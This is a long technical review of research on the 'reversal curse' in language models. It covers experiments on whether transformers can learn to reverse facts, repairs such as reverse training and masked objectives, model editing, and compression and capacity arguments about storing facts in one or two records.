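Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, report the clearest success. They made up six relations, each with an inverse, and two separate groups of entities. The larger group had between 2,500 and 100,000 entities, and the smaller was always three-fifths its size. Each entity was a single token with no name and its own embedding, a learned list of numbers. The models were standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers, trained to predict the last entity in a fact from the other entity and the relation. They saw both orders of every fact about the larger group, but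 only one order, chosen at random, of each fact about the smaller group. Wang and Sun then tested them on the missing order.

Wang and Sun measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/k, where k is the position of the right answer in the model's ranking of all the candidates. Their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. If a model puts the right answer first for a share p of the queries, every other query contributes at most 1/2, so

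MRR ≤ p + (1 − p)/2, and therefore p ≥ 2 × MRR − 1.

The lowest-scoring model therefore answered at least 62% of the reverse queries correctly, and the highest-scoring model at least 95%. These figures are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun reported each model's best test result from any point in training. They also trained for three million steps, so the models with the smallest dataset saw each fact tens of thousands of times. Still, a model that could not reverse facts would not have scored this well at any point.

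Even the one-layer networks succeeded, scoring from 0.82 to 0.96. This doesn't contradict Hanlin Zhu's proof, which covers only a simplified one-layer network. In a standard one-layer transformer, all entities pass through the same weights, so what the network learns from one pair can affect another.

Wang and Sun then gave the entities names and changed little else. Each name had two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. With 50,000 entities in the larger group, the version without names had scored about 0.95. With names, accuracy on reverse queries was 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth.

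### Two failures with single-token entities

The number of tokens in a name doesn't explain everything, because models also failed to reverse facts in two other experiments that used single-token entities. In one, described in an appendix, Nwadike and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on facts that paired tokens from one list of 10,000 with tokens from another, using a single relation, such as "kicks", and its inverse, "is kicked by". The model saw every fact in the forward order and half of them in the inverse form too. It scored zero on the inverse form of the other half. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that a model trained on next-token prediction can't learn to generalize reversal, even with examples. Wang and Sun's results with nameless entities show that this conclusion is too strong.

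*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) reports the other failure. Its Simple Reversal dataset has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data contains 20,000 facts in the forward order and the reverses of 19,800 of them, leaving 200 reverses for the test. Models trained on these 39,800 sequences scored close to zero on the test, although 99% of the facts appeared in both orders. Coda-Forno and colleagues later got the same result. A model that learned to fill in blanks answered all 200 test questions correctly, so a network could learn the answers.

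| Training data | Facts in both orders | Tokens per entity | Facts per entity | Correct on reverse queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nameless entities, smallest set | about 7,500 | 1 | 6 | at least 62% |
| Nameless entities, larger set | about 150,000 | 1 | 6 | at least 88% |
| The larger set with two-token names | about 150,000 | 2 | 6 | 0.0% |
| Two lists of 10,000 tokens | about 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
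| Simple Reversal | 19,800 | 1 | about 40 | close to 0% |

The approximate counts assume that the researchers paired every entity once per relation. Even if the counts are somewhat off, the number of examples doesn't separate the successes from the failures. The smallest successful dataset had fewer two-way facts than Simple Reversal, and the largest dataset in the table appears once as a success and once as a complete failure.

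### One vector or two

A more promising explanation is how the network represents an entity when reading it and when giving it as an answer. Every language model has a vector for each token it can read and a vector for each token it can output. Some designs use the same vector for both purposes, and others learn two. Let u(a) be the vector for reading entity a, and v(a) the vector for answering with it. Given a and a relation r, the network's score for b is

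score(b | a, r) = v(b) · h(u(a), r),

where h stands for everything the network computes in between. Training on this fact pulls v(b) towards the output of h, and adjusts u(a) and the weights inside h. But the score for the reverse query is

score(a | b, r⁻¹) = v(a) · h(u(b), r⁻¹),

which depends on u(b) and v(a).

In the pairs that Nwadike and colleagues tested, b had appeared only at the end of a sequence during training, so the model had never had to predict anything after reading it. If their network had separate input and output vectors, u(b) kept its random initial value, and no number of examples about other pairs could have taught the model which entity went with b. They don't report whether the vectors were separate, but because that design is common and would guarantee a score of zero, their experiment is weak evidence about whether examples can teach reversal.

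With a single vector for both purposes, training on the forward fact changes the same vector that the model reads in the reverse query. Information about a can then reach the reverse query, and examples can teach the network how to use it. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose that the network scores a fact by multiplying the two entities' vectors with a matrix for the relation, aᵀMb. Transposing a single number doesn't change it, so

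aᵀMb = bᵀMᵀa.

If each entity has the same vector in both positions, a network that has learned from its examples that the inverse relation uses the matrix Mᵀ will give every fact and its reverse the same score, including facts it has seen in only one order. If an entity has a separate vector for each position, the two scores are computed from different numbers and are no longer equal.

Wang and Sun trained their network on nameless entities by comparing its prediction with the embeddings of all the entities and relations, which implies that each entity had a single vector, used as both input and prediction target. They chose the direction of each fact at random, so the tested entities came first in some facts and last in others.

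Using the same token vectors for reading and answering didn't help once entities had two-token names. Wang and Sun tested networks with shared and separate vectors, and both scored 0.0%. Sharing token vectors doesn't create a shared vector for each entity. The network has to build a representation of "Tom Smith" after reading both tokens, and to answer "Tom Smith" it has to predict "Tom" and then "Smith".

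The failure on Simple Reversal is still unexplained. Its entities are single tokens, and each comes first in about 40 training sequences and last in about 40, so a model gets plenty of practice both reading an entity and answering with it. One possible reason for the failure is that each entity takes part in about 40 facts rather than six, which may make it harder for one vector to store them all in a usable form. Simple Reversal also puts up to five random tokens on each side of a fact, whereas Wang and Sun's models were trained on the fact alone. Differences in the training procedure could matter too. Two useful tests would be to train the same network on Simple Reversal with shared and then with separate vectors, and to cut the number of relations to six.

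### Wang and Sun's diagnosis

Wang and Sun connect the reversal curse to the binding problem, the question in neuroscience of how a brain combines information from different places into one percept or piece of knowledge. They suggest that transformers have two weaknesses in binding information.

Wang and Sun call one of them inconsistency. When a model reads "Tom Smith", its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of the person. When it is about to answer "Tom Smith", its upper layers form a representation of him. They conjecture that nothing in ordinary training makes the model treat these two representations as the same person, so it can't combine what it learned about Smith as a subject with what it learned about him as an answer.

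The other weakness is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another with a similar name. Suppose that two names activate the units of a layer by the amounts α and β, and that the layer turns these activations into representations a and b. Wang and Sun show that a training step with learning rate η and error L changes a by

Δa = −η ( ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a + (α · β) ∂L/∂b ).

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error. The second term moves it in a direction that suits b, and disappears only if the two names activate entirely different units. "Tom Smith" and "Tom Stone" share a token, so their activations probably overlap, and training on a fact about Smith will also change the representation of Stone. The formula leaves out some parts of a real layer and treats the activations as fixed.

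To test the diagnosis, they built a model in which the two representations had to agree. It uses an idea from Yann LeCun called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, in which a network predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of its input, not the input itself. Lower layers turn each name into a vector, and upper layers predict the vector of the entity that should come next. Training rewards the model when its prediction p is closer to the vector c⁺ of the correct entity than to the vectors of other entities in the same batch. In its simplest form, the error is

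L = −log [ exp(p · c⁺) / Σₖ exp(p · cₖ) ].

The lower layers also produce the target vectors, so Tom Smith has the same vector as an answer and as a subject. This restores the condition under which reversal worked for the nameless entities.

With one lower layer and one upper layer, the JEPA model scored 0.864 on data where ordinary transformers had failed completely. With three lower and eighteen upper layers, it scored only 0.230. When 20 entities instead of 10 shared each name token, the deeper models' scores fell close to zero. These results support Wang and Sun's prediction that entanglement would get worse with depth and with more similar names.

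Making the layers wider helped only a little. A memory layer helped much more, because it gives almost every name its own units. Such a layer is extremely wide but activates only a few units at a time. The two versions had nearly the same number of parameters (61.1 million and 61.4 million), so the gain didn't come from extra capacity. However, an ordinary transformer with a memory layer still couldn't reverse anything. Separating similar names seems to help only once the model represents each entity consistently.

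These experiments are good evidence that consistent representations make reversal possible, because Wang and Sun changed this one feature and reversal appeared. They are weaker evidence about ordinary language models, whose representations Wang and Sun didn't measure. The JEPA model also has an easier task, because it only has to produce a vector, not write out a name, and the researchers compare that vector with the vectors of all the known entities. And it needed help that models trained on ordinary text don't get. Wang and Sun specified where in the network to find the entities, and they designed its memory layer on the assumption that no entity has two names, though some people do.

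Wang and Sun also offer an answer to gwern's question about why anyone should care. A model that has learned that X is 5, that Y is 3 and that X plus Y is Z can store the value of Z only if it can go back from 8 to Z. Their JEPA model learned to chain such inferences from up to 6,500 facts stored in its weights, and outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in context. However, they had trained it specifically on this kind of arithmetic, and newer models have since replaced the two it was compared with.

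### Families in shuffled order

Models can sometimes reverse facts even when the names span several tokens. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports near-perfect reversal in some ordinary transformers trained from scratch. The researchers invented 1,000 families of ten people and described them with eight relations, such as "husband", "daughter" and "father". For half of the families, the training text included all 36 facts about each family. For the other half, it left out every "father" and "mother" fact, so the text might state that Cody's daughter is Jamie but never that Jamie's father is Cody. The researchers then tested the models on these 6,000 missing facts.

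All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but their test scores varied widely. The scores depended partly on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so discourages complicated solutions. No model succeeded with weight decay below 1.0. At higher values, some models reached nearly 100% while others still failed, even when they differed only in their random starting point. The failing model that the researchers studied closely scored below 40%. A model that recognized the family and guessed among its three fathers would score about 33%.

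The researchers then looked for the matrix structure described above, in which aᵀMb is high when the relation holds between a and b, and found it in the successful model but not in the failing one. In the successful model's middle layers, matrices estimated from some families identified the right relative in other families more than 95% of the time. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a usable matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father".

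Successful models also handled corrections better. When the researchers fine-tuned a single layer to give one woman a different husband, these models usually updated related facts too, such as the new husband's wife and the children's father. Failing models learned the correction but almost none of its consequences. Across the models, the strength of the matrix structure predicted how well they updated related facts (R² = 0.939). Much of this correlation may reflect the difference between successful and failing models, so it doesn't establish that the matrices cause the updating.

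This is the best evidence that a standard transformer can learn something close to the algebra of family relations, but it has a serious weakness as a test of reversal. Each family's facts form a single document, and the researchers shuffled the sentences of every document in 1,000 different ways. The shuffling often put Jamie's name before Cody's, even though the text stated their relation in only one direction, so the model had a lot of practice at predicting "Cody" in texts that had already mentioned Jamie.

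The names were also easier than Wang and Sun's. Everyone in a family had the same middle and last names, which the question included, so the model only had to choose one of ten first names.

### A recipe without reversed facts

Ma and colleagues instead use the uninformative sentences from their one-layer proof, which they call an Identity Bridge. Their training data contain no facts in both orders, so they don't test whether varied examples help. They tried the sentences on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already learned how husbands and wives are related.

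The obvious version failed. After fine-tuning on 100 invented marriages, together with sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to name Bob's wife. What worked was a more roundabout set of questions and answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The idea is that the model learns to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike, because asking for the name of either gives "Bob". It has also learned that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so it may answer "Alice" when asked for Bob's wife. With this recipe, the model answered about half of the reverse queries correctly, both for marriages and for parents and children, compared with none without it.

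The recipe also gives the model practice answering with "Alice" and reading "Bob", which it doesn't get from forward facts alone. This fits the explanation based on vectors for reading and answering, although Ma and colleagues don't put it this way.

As Wang and Sun would expect, accuracy fell sharply when names had more tokens. It was close to 100% when Ma and colleagues replaced the names with one-token numbers, about 50% with two-token names, and 10% with three-token names such as "Catalina". Accuracy also varied with weight decay, and was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

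Many of the errors probably come from the model copying a name from the question. The answer to "The wife of Alice's husband is" is Alice, so the model can learn to repeat whatever name it sees and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. Early in training it did this almost every time.

### What examples do teach

Lampinen and colleagues explain why a model might learn to reverse facts and still fail to recall them in reverse. They borrow the term "latent learning" from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water, but later went straight to whichever they needed. The rats had learned the locations before they had any use for them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training on next-token prediction mostly fails to produce this kind of learning, and they count the reverse of a fact as information that isn't useful during training.

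An eighth of the documents in Simple Reversal contained a fact followed by its reverse. The models learned from these to reverse facts in their context almost perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a model a perfect search tool, which placed the relevant training document in the model's context along with some irrelevant ones. This model answered most of the 200 questions that the other models had failed. When they removed the documents that stated facts both ways and kept the search tool, accuracy fell to about 12%. So varied examples taught the models to reverse facts, but only when those facts were already in their context.

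Varied data can also help a model guess. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used a larger dataset about categories and their properties, with 64 possible answers to each question. Ordinary models did fairly well on reversed facts when similar things had similar properties. A model that has learned that eagles are birds, and that other birds have wings, can connect eagles with wings without recalling any particular sentence. Scores dropped when the researchers chose wrong answers that fitted such clues as well as the right one did. Web text contains many such clues, but they would not help much with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, since nothing about her name suggests a film star.

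Prior training on ordinary text doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on three datasets of invented facts, many of them given in both orders. One dataset contained comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and included the reverse of 40% of them. After training on next-token prediction, the model scored close to zero on the missing reverses in all three datasets. There were only 100 comparisons, but the model had presumably seen "more dangerous than" and "less dangerous than" many times before fine-tuning.

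### How much data is enough?

People who say that models only need enough varied data are right that it can be enough. Using nameless entities, Wang and Sun showed that a standard transformer trained only to predict what comes next can learn from facts it saw in both orders to reverse others it saw in only one. Left-to-right training therefore doesn't make reversal impossible in principle.

More data may not be enough for a model that reads ordinary names. In the experiment closest to that situation, training on 50,000 entities with facts in both orders produced no correct answers, and changing how the network represented the entities helped far more than adding examples. The successes with longer names relied on documents that mixed the order of the people or on training sentences written for the purpose. All of these experiments are tiny compared with the training of a commercial model,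 so reversal might still appear at a much larger scale. But anyone who expects that would have to explain why training on 19,800 two-way facts about single-token entities didn't let the model reverse the other 200.

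## When training repairs reversal, does the model hold one record or two?

Training a model to fill in blanks let it reverse those 200 facts, so changing what a model has to predict can work where adding examples does not. Researchers have developed several repairs of this kind. But a repaired model may have learned a second one-way record of each fact, from B to A, rather than a single record it can use in both directions.

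### Training on reversed text

The simplest repair changes only the text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, researchers at Meta trained models on each document both as written and back to front. The models still predicted each token from those to its left, and the researchers describe the reversed text as a second language for the models to learn. Reversing the word order turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so one version kept names intact. Another cut the text into random chunks and reversed their order.

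The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on invented celebrities. When the text gave the name first, the model could not produce any name from a description after ordinary fine-tuning, but it scored 99% after fine-tuning with reversed chunks. When the text gave the description first, reversed chunks raised recall of the description from the name from 4% to 70%. The gains were much smaller when the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on ordinary documents. Given a real celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the best version named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained normally with the same computation.

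In reversed text, Pfeiffer comes before Cruise, so a model trained on it doesn't have to reverse anything when asked about her son. In the comments on the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues, Nanda expected this kind of training to work but thought it sidestepped the interesting problem, which is that training on "A is B" doesn't teach a model "B is A". Gwern, who had suggested the idea, considered predicting earlier words just as legitimate as predicting later ones. Even if he is right, such training can still produce two records of the same fact, one for each order.

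When researchers at Meta reversed invented biographies for training but kept names intact, a model given all six of a person's attributes produced the full name 99% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. When they reversed the word order throughout, which put the last name first, the model got 99.3% of last names right and no full names. It seems to have learned how the reversed text continues rather than how to look up a record of the person. With facts in their original order, models also often can't produce the later part of a name without first writing out the earlier part.

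### Hiding words

Other repairs hide some words and train the model to fill them in. In the earlier example of two couples, hiding "Bob" in "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the row of scores for Alice. Hiding "Alice" instead trains the row for Bob, which next-token prediction left at zero.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reports that a ten-billion-parameter model answered 74% of reverse queries after learning to fill in blanks, and none after next-token training. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama while letting it use both earlier and later words. Its reverse score rose by about 70 percentage points, even though it went back to working from left to right when answering.

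Masked fine-tuning has a similar effect without changing the network's architecture. Each training example contains a passage with some words blanked out, followed by the complete passage, which the model learns to predict. If the first copy reads "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the film's title is already in the model's context when it must produce "Daphne Barrington".

Masked diffusion models, such as the one Yihua Zhu's group tested, also learn by restoring hidden words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that this training objective only partly explains why they suffer less from the curse. Filling the blank in "___ is married to Bob" teaches a model to produce "Alice" to the left of "Bob". But in "Bob is married to ___", the blank is on the right, and it isn't obvious why training on the first sentence should help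 the model fill it.

The proposed explanation concerns a one-layer network, in which the presence of "Bob" adds

α · Y(Alice, Bob)

to the score of "Alice" as the missing word. Here Y(Alice, Bob) measures how strongly "Bob" supports "Alice", and α is how much attention the blank pays to the position of "Bob". Many current models encode positions in a way that affects α but not Y. Training with the blank on the left increases Y(Alice, Bob), and the model can use the same number when the blank is on the right, provided it still pays enough attention to "Bob".

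Experiments fit this account. The researchers trained one-layer masked and next-token networks on pairs of letters in a single order. When the order was reversed, the masked networks restored between 34% and 56% of the missing letters with the most common way of encoding positions, and the next-token networks restored none. The masked networks scored above 99% with an encoding that better preserves the attention pattern, but 28% or less with one that mixes position into the representation of each word, and therefore into Y. The researchers also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on statements about parents and children in one order. The right answer became steadily more probable in the other order, but never as probable as in the trained one.

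The two sentences share the link from Bob to Alice. The link from Alice to Bob depends on a different entry in the matrix, Y(Bob, Alice), which training increases when it hides "Bob". The theory explains why a link from Bob to Alice works on either side of the verb, but it gives no reason for the links in the two directions to be one record, or even to agree.

### Which names the model practices producing

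Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether a repaired model holds one record or two. They compared two methods, filling in blanks and masked fine-tuning, on facts whose reverse the models had not seen. Next-token prediction scored close to zero on these facts. They call the first entity in the forward sentence the source and the second the target.

| Dataset | Filling in blanks | Masked copy before full text | Either method, source never hidden |
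|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of made-up things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns of scores don't show which method is better, because Coda-Forno and colleagues used different models for the comparisons and celebrities. They used a 340-million-parameter BERT for filling in blanks and a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for the other method.

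In the last column, where training never hid the source, the models still saw both entities together and had to restore other words, but they could not answer a single reverse query. The model therefore has to practice producing A while it can see B, because seeing the words on both sides is not enough. On Simple Reversal, even this practice did not reliably work for filling in blanks unless training sometimes hid the target too.

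Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried hiding the source and the relation word but never the target. The resulting model scored zero on *forward* queries, although it had seen the target in every training sentence. So the model can fail in either direction if it doesn't practice that direction, as one would expect if it kept a separate record for each. But a model with a shared record might also fail if it had never learned to produce one of the names in that position.

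After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the repaired models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they did not just associate the two names regardless of what the sentence said about them. They avoided the over-reversal that Kassner's group found in BERT. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a fill-in-the-blank model could therefore count as generalizing properly if judged by its behavior.

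### Looking for a shared record inside

To see how the models store the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that researchers often regard as a network's memory. They took these at the point where the model was about to answer, and compared pairs of activation vectors u and v by cosine distance,

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

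which is zero when the vectors point the same way. Averaged over 20 facts, the forward and reverse versions of a fact remained far apart in both kinds of repaired model. In the model that filled in blanks, the reverse was about as far from the forward version as an unrelated fact was.

The distance between the activations rules out the simplest kind of shared record, in which both questions put the network into nearly the same state. It is weaker evidence against a shared record that the model uses earlier. Just before answering, the model has to produce "Pfeiffer" for one question and "Cruise" for the other, so the activations would differ somewhat even if both answers came from the same record.

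A consistent rule could also connect two distant states. To look for one, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted each fact's reverse state from its forward state. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell these differences from the differences between the forward states of two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In the model that filled in blanks, the classifier failed mainly when the two facts had the same source.

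This means the activations had no recognizable direction corresponding to "reverse this fact". Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that a systematic nonlinear mapping could still connect the two states. The test could also miss some linear mappings. Suppose that each forward state consists of two halves, (x, y), and reversing the fact swaps them to give (y, x). The difference is (x − y, y − x). If x and y have the same average across facts, this difference averages zero, and so does the difference between two unrelated facts. Logistic regression would then have no difference in averages to use and would do no better than guessing, even though swapping the halves is a linear mapping.

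The two measurements also conflict on how the models organize their facts. The distances suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by source more strongly than filling in blanks does, but the classifier's errors suggest the opposite. The results still fit two separate records more naturally than one, because neither measurement showed a special connection between a fact and its reverse.

### Changing one direction

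A more direct test is to change the fact in one direction and see whether the other direction changes too. If someone edits a model to answer that Alice's husband is Ed instead of Bob, and the model has one record for both directions, it should also answer that Ed's wife is Alice. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most existing methods for editing left-to-right models did badly on the reversed question.

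*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) tried this on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, whose training already hides either entity. The researchers first traced where the models look up facts by hiding the subject of a sentence and restoring internal states until the right answer returned. The first attention layer brings the wording of the relation to the position of whichever entity is visible, and about eight subsequent layers use the entity and relation together to look up the fact. The lookup therefore happens at the visible entity, whereas Coda-Forno's group took its measurements at the blank.

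Guo and colleagues then edited those early layers. The table shows scores on reverse questions. The scores start above zero because the unedited models already favored the new answer in some cases.

| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.35% | 20.26% |
| forward only | 22.52% | 20.13% |
| forward and reverse | 42.03% | 72.97% |
| forward and reverse, fitted to many partly hidden versions of the statement | 63.24% | 83.57% |

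The forward-only edits succeeded about 95% of the time on the original statement but had almost no effect on reverse questions. In LLaDA, a reverse question activated only 8% of a forward edit. Adding a separate reverse edit raised this to 56%. Forward edits did raise scores by 8 and 14 points on reverse questions that asked for a judgment instead of a name. If such a question mentions both entities, the model may be able to check the edited fact in the forward direction.

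A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because an editing method can attach a correction to one route into memory without changing a shared record. But ordinary fine-tuning, with limits on how much the weights could change, also failed, slightly lowering both models' scores on reverse questions.

Edits sometimes carry over, as they did in the successful models trained on artificial families. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* tested 50 edits per model, all on families whose marriages were stated from both sides in the training text. Before the edits, both the successful and the failing models answered correctly about these marriages in both directions. Two models can therefore give the same correct answers even though the facts are connected in only one of them. The researchers don't know whether large models trained on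 ordinary text ever form such connections.

### Would two linked copies be enough?

In the LessWrong discussion, AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that a network may store versions of the same fact for different contexts, as a denormalized database does. A normalized database stores a family's address once, and each family member's entry points to it. A denormalized database copies the address into every entry, which makes lookups faster but takes more space. If the family moves, someone has to change every copy. A network could similarly have one entry for Pfeiffer under "Tom Cruise" and another for Cruise under "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

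Storing a fact and its reverse separately contradicts the shared-record claim, but not necessarily the broader idea of a unified model, which requires only that the model treat the two as equivalent. Many databases keep several copies of a record and update them automatically, so someone looking up an address can't tell that there is more than one. If a network linked its copies this reliably, its knowledge should count as unified even though it was stored twice.

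The copies in repaired models don't seem to be linked in this way. Masked training can create both from one sentence, but only because it trains the model in both directions. Changing one copy usually leaves the other unchanged. A model could then output both "Alice's husband is Ed" and "Bob's wife is Alice", which a unified model would not do. Coda-Forno and colleagues propose training methods that would tie the directions together, for instance by giving them shared keys or penalizing inconsistent answers. Editing a fact in one direction would be a good test of whether such a method had worked.

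## When is one shared record cheaper than two one-way records?

Storing every fact twice takes more space than storing it once. Some therefore argue that language models should eventually develop shared records, because a model that learns to predict text also learns to compress it. One commenter on the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues had expected training to compress text into something like a world model, with an abstract association between Cruise and Pfeiffer that the model could unpack into many different sentences. The reversal curse made the commenter think that models either were closer to "stochastic parrots" than they had supposed or had much stranger world models.

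### Prediction as compression

The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how it applies to language models. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token that came next, divides that part in the same way, and repeats this until the text ends. The code for the text is a binary number that identifies the final interval. A more probable text leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to identify. Anyone with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text exactly.

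A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds one bit to the code, and a token with probability 1/1,000 adds about ten. The whole text takes about

L = −Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

bits, which is the same quantity that next-token training minimizes. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) starts from this equivalence and finds a roughly linear relation between how well models compress text and how well they do on benchmarks.

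Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. The ordinary compression program gzip reached 32.3%. But whoever decodes the text also needs the model, and with two bytes for each of Chinchilla's parameters, the total came to 140 times the size of the original. The full cost of describing some data D with the help of a model M is

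L(M) + L(D | M),

the length of the model plus the length of the data as encoded with it. This sum is the description length, and the minimum description length principle recommends the model that makes it smallest. When Delétang and colleagues trained small transformers on Wikipedia text, they found that each dataset had a best model size, beyond which additional parameters cost more than they saved.

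A record of facts can shorten the total description because many sentences depend on the same fact. Newspapers, encyclopedias and gossip columns may mention one marriage in hundreds of ways. A list of those sentences grows with each new one, whereas a single record of who married whom, combined with knowledge of English, makes all of them easier to predict. Whether the record should also work in reverse depends on how much length that adds.

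### A thousand names

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that a text describes 1,000 invented people, each with a unique description, and always gives the name first. The compressor already has a list of the names and a list of the descriptions, so it only has to record which belongs with which. There are 1,000! possible pairings, and picking out one of them takes

log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits.

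If the text also states some of these facts with the description first, the compressor could keep a second table for looking up names from descriptions. Building that table without using the first one takes another 8,530 bits to cover all 1,000 people, for a total of about 17,060. Alternatively, the compressor could add a mechanism that reads the first table backwards. If that mechanism takes 2,000 bits, equivalent to about 250 characters of code, the total is about 10,530 bits.

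The mechanism for reversing facts takes the same number of bits however many facts it reverses. Separate entries for k of N people take log₂[N!/(N − k)!] bits, which grows with k.

| Facts also stated in reverse | Separate reverse entries | Reversal mechanism | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 990 bits | 2,000 bits | separate entries |
| 200 | 1,960 bits | 2,000 bits | about equal |
| 500 | 4,760 bits | 2,000 bits | mechanism |
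| 1,000 | 8,530 bits | 2,000 bits | mechanism |

The exact break-even point is 204 facts. When k is small compared with N, each separate entry costs about log₂ N bits, so a mechanism costing R bits breaks even at roughly

k ≈ R / log₂ N.

With a million people instead of a thousand, each entry takes 20 bits instead of ten, and the mechanism saves as many bits as it uses after about 100 facts. Repeating the same reversed fact does not add to the savings, because the compressor can store a separate entry for that fact once and reuse it.

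The same mechanism can serve several relations. If a text covers composers, directors and explorers, with 1,000 people and 100 reversed facts in each group, separate entries take about 2,970 bits, while one shared mechanism still takes 2,000. The compressor must also record which relations it may reverse, but this takes only about one bit to mark a relation as symmetric, or about ten to name its inverse from a list of 1,000 relations.

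### How much room does a model have?

A network has a fixed number of parameters, so the disadvantage of storing a second record depends partly on what else could use the space. Estimates of capacity mostly fall between two and four bits per parameter, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured how many invented facts a model could store. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-type models on random data, which models can only memorize, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

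*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives lower bounds on the capacity of small adapters, which hold the changes from fine-tuning while the original weights stay fixed. One of these bounds is 2.00 bits per parameter. In some runs with large datasets, the adapter learned the overall statistics of the random tokens but did not learn any sequence well enough for it to count as memorized. So a model doesn't necessarily fill its capacity in the training time available.

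At two bits per parameter, the table of 1,000 names would fit into about 4,300 parameters, so a model with billions of parameters could easily store it twice. The choice between one record and two matters more when it applies to everything a model knows. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measures capacity with invented biographies, in which each person's attributes amount to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. At two bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could hold the attributes of about 42 million such people. If it also stored a separate entry for finding each person from their description, at about 23 bits each, it could hold only about 28 million.

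Real facts may be just as hard to memorize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the facts to memorize everything in the public database Wikidata.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who chooses the items with the most value for the space they take up. They trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the biographies' share exceeded 30%.

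Gu and colleagues explain this by assuming an ideal learner that makes the best use of its capacity. If questions about a fact make up a share p of the text, each bit the learner spends on storing that fact lowers its average loss by p bits. The learner will store the fact only if this beats the best alternative use of the space, such as learning more about ordinary web text. Larger models have already used up the more valuable alternatives, so rarer facts become worth storing. The theory predicts that the frequency a fact needs falls with model size M as

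f ∼ 1 / M^(α+1),

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In a test with invented biographies, the measured exponent was 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

If forward and reverse entries are separate, a fact can be above this threshold in one direction and below it in the other. Many articles name Tom Cruise and then his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but very few name her first, so it might be worth storing only the forward entry. A larger model could then store the reverse entry too without learning a general way to reverse facts.

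Suppose that a model has already stored the 1,000 forward facts from the example, and that each reverse question makes up a share p of the text. Each bit used for a separate reverse entry lowers the loss by p. A shared mechanism for answering reverse questions takes 2,000 bits and lowers the loss by 8,530p, or about 4.3p per bit. It is therefore still worth storing when p is slightly too low to justify any separate reverse entry. If the text states only 100 of the facts in reverse, the mechanism lowers the loss by just 0.5p per bit, and separate entries are the better use of space.

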